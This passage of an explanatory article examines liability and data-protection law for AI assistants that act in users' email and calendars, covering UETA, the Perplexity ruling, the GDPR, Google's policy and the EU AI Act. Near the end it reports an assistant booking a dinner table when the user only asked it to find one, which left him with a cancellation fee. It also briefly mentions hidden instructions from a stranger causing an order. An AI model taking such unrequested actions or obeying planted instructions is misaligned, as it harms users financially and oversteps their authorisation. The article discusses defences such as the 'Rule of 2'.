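It's harder to say what happens if a stranger's hidden instructions caused the order. The parent could argue that the order wasn't their act, as with a forged signature. UETA's drafters received a memo proposing defences for malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation", according to a newsletter from the software company TinyFish, but the Act doesn't list them.

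### Tool or independent actor

UETA's drafters described an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, but expected that courts might adapt the definition if software became autonomous. In August 2026, a US appeals court still viewed a modern assistant as a tool of its user.

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet assistant shopped on Amazon for its users. In March, a district judge blocked the assistant, in a case that depended largely on whether the users' consent was enough authorisation (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on 4 August. It reasoned that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges also worried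 that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

The judges limited the ruling to anti-hacking law and left open whether Perplexity might have to pay for harm its assistant causes. The law firm ZwillGen points out that they also didn't rule out that a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer counts as the one gaining access. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

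This should give integrators little reassurance, and it may even be bad for users, because a website can enforce its terms against the person who accessed it. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman highlights a footnote that leaves Amazon free to do so.

CIANum rejects the idea that an agent is a passive tool, because agents have some autonomy and several companies shape what they do. This is compatible with the American ruling, since a court can treat the user as the person who accessed an account and still hold a company liable for a badly designed assistant.

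### A file shared with the wrong person

In Europe, a misdirected file falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has its own version. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and has fewer duties.

Suppose a school employee asks an assistant to share a list of pupils' allergies with Sam, a teacher, but the assistant shares it with a parent named Sam. The school is the controller, so it has to report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It also has to tell the families if the risk is high. ICO's *Tech futures*, a 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, stresses that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use. The Dutch regulator gave a similar warning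 in February, according to the law firm Covington.

The integrator would normally be a processor. Under the GDPR, a processor has to pay compensation only if it broke its own duties or departed from the controller's instructions. The school would argue that it never instructed anyone to share the list with that Sam, and the integrator would argue that it followed the instruction it was given, which was to share the list with "Sam". CIANum gives an email sent to the wrong recipient as an example of an error that can be hard to trace to one of the companies involved. The log described earlier would help show whether the address came from the employee's request, the model or the connector's code.

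If a parent shares a family file by mistake, the GDPR mostly doesn't apply to the parent, because it exempts purely personal and household activities. It still applies to the companies that supply the assistant.

### Data protection rules for everyday writes

An organisation also has to follow the GDPR when nothing has gone wrong. It must limit personal data to what the task needs, which is harder with an assistant than with a form. In an example from the law firm Freshfields, a single request to reschedule client meetings can set off calendar access, searches and outgoing messages without a human deciding on any individual step. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, gives the example of an agent that finds out whether one employee is on an event's guest list by asking the organiser about that person instead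 of downloading the whole list. An assistant can similarly check when a colleague is free without reading the titles of their appointments.

The data must also be accurate. According to Covington, the ICO accepts that how accurate it must be can vary with the context and the risk of harm. A school would therefore need stricter checks for an assistant that updates allergy lists than for one that adds cake sales to the calendar. CIANum warns that outdated or contradictory information can spread between an agent's separate memories. Correcting a wrong date in the calendar may therefore not be enough if the assistant has also stored it in memory.

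For security, the AEPD recommends a "Rule of 2" as a minimum, under which an agent shouldn't combine uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and automatic action. In the guidance's example, if an assistant that answers email automatically accepts messages from anyone and can search private files, a person should approve its replies. This rule is stricter than the "lethal trifecta" mentioned earlier, because any automatic action counts, including a change to the agent's own memory.

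A mailbox also contains information about people who never connected an assistant, such as the teacher who wrote about a pupil's illness. An organisation needs a legal basis for any additional use of their data. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that health data needs a further justification, even if the agent came across it by accident. These people can ask for access, correction or deletion, but they may not know that an assistant has read their email or which company to ask.

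The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Adding sports day to a calendar doesn't qualify, but automatically emailing a family to refuse a school place could. Having an employee approve the refusal doesn't necessarily avoid the restriction, and it wouldn't if the employee approved 100 refusals without reading them. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court required human involvement to have a real influence on the outcome, according to CIANum.

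### Google's rules for integrators

Integrators also have to follow Google's user data policy, wherever they are based. They may request Gmail, Drive, Chat and Meet permissions only for uses Google lists. For Gmail, these include productivity features such as AI summaries, and services that turn emails into travel itineraries, a use similar to turning a school letter into calendar entries. Google doesn't allow one-off exports of email. Calendar has no such list, but the general rules cover it.

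An integrator may not ask for permissions to "future proof" its product. If its assistant can't send email yet, it can't request `gmail.send` until that feature exists. Immediately before asking for consent, the integrator must explain what data it wants, and it can't leave that explanation to a privacy policy. A user who closes the window hasn't agreed. These duties apply in addition to app verification.

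Google also limits what happens to the data afterwards. The integrator may use it only for features that users can plainly see in the product. It may not sell the data, use it for advertising or credit decisions, or train an AI model with it, except a model personalised for that user. Its employees may read a user's data only in limited circumstances, such as to investigate abuse or when the user has given documented consent for them to view specific messages. An independent integrator that sends a user's emails to another company's model is transferring data. Google permits such transfers only to provide or improve the feature, and only with the user's consent.

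The required security measures include encrypting stored tokens and protecting against prompt injection. After a suspected breach, the integrator must notify Google promptly and before making any public statement.

If an integrator breaks the rules, Google can restrict or remove its access to user data. The family might find out when the connector stops working. Google's policy offers users no compensation, so a parent who suffers a loss would have to rely on the integrator's terms or the law.

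### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep and train on

The two companies' terms for connected Google accounts are similar, and both contain an exception that users could easily miss:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Data fetched directly from Google | Not used to train its general models | Not used to train its models |
| Main exceptions | Content the user pastes or uploads, content in ChatGPT's responses, and chats submitted as feedback | Content the user pastes, and specific details in Claude's responses, if a consumer user has allowed training |
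| How long it's kept | With the chat. Deletion follows within 30 days, with exceptions for de-identified data, security and legal duties | With the chat, until the user deletes it |

Suppose the assistant finds the school letter in Gmail and lists the 40 dates in the chat for the parent to check. Neither company trains on the email itself. But the list is part of the assistant's response, so if a consumer account allows training, the child's school, trips and appointments may still be used for it. A parent who doesn't want this can turn training off. OpenAI says it then won't use app data to improve its models, even when the data appears in a conversation.

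If a list of dates copied from an email still counts as Google user data, the exception for responses is hard to reconcile with Google's ban on training. The published terms don't make clear whether such a list counts.

At OpenAI, disconnecting Google doesn't delete existing chats or saved memories, so the user has to delete those separately. At Anthropic, deleting a chat also deletes the data that Claude retrieved for it. Vogel, citing TechCrunch, describes a tester of the assistant Instinct who received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account.

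### Whether the EU AI Act covers an office assistant

The EU AI Act applies to assistants, but its strictest duties rarely apply to those that manage email and calendars. Agents count as AI systems, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, but the requirements for human oversight and automatic logging cover only high-risk systems. These requirements start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Organisations that use a high-risk system will generally have to keep its logs for at least six months, according to AAIF.

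Whether a use is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on the software. Adding meetings to a calendar isn't high-risk, but using the same assistant to rank job applicants from their emails or to decide on school admissions probably would be.

Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have applied to AI that interacts with people. An assistant that answers a teacher's emails for a parent, without the parent's review, probably has to make clear that it's an AI. This requirement is less obvious for a draft that the parent reviews and sends.

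### Whether connecting an account is consent to each action

An investor named Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he ended up with a $200 cancellation fee, according to a Forbes report that Vogel cites in a Fortune opinion piece published on 31 October 2026. Vogel, who heads EqualAI, which promotes AI governance, argues that permission to read an inbox shouldn't automatically become permission to send email, and that users should know what safeguards apply before an assistant spends money or shares sensitive data.

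Others give more weight to the user's original decision to connect. After US banks found outside agents in customers' accounts, the White House adviser David Sacks replied that the data had been shared willingly. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank wouldn't let unvetted agents in. Vogel thinks both sides have a point. Another argument for treating the connection as consent is practical, since a user who has to confirm everything might as well do the task by hand.

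A commentary on Mondaq observes that it is also harder to identify what a user agreed to when the agreement is spread over settings and permissions. For example, a parent may have granted the `calendar.events` permission in December, turned on Auto mode in January and typed "sort out the school dates" in February. None of these steps alone shows that the parent wanted the assistant to delete last year's entries.

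Google's policy leans towards more specific consent. As an example of asking in context, it has integrators "granularly require users to confirm" an agent's use of a tool. It doesn't specify whether users must confirm every call or only once per tool, and a standing approval is compatible only with confirming once per tool.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the answer can depend on who is relying on the consent. A valid token is a reasonable basis for Google to accept a request. A photographer who receives an order from the parent's address can usually take it at face value. The integrator has the parent's actual request, so it has a much weaker case for treating a months-old permission as proof that the parent wanted a particular write. The last point is an argument about what the law should recognise, not a settled rule.

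Technical standards could make an assistant's authority easier to check. OAuth Token Exchange, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2020, lets a token identify both the user and the software acting for them. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents. Companies are also developing their own protocols. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, sellers can use some of these to learn the limits of an agent's authority to buy.

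An ordinary email carries none of this information. The photographer would see an order from the parent's address, with no sign that an assistant wrote it or that the parent had only asked for a price.
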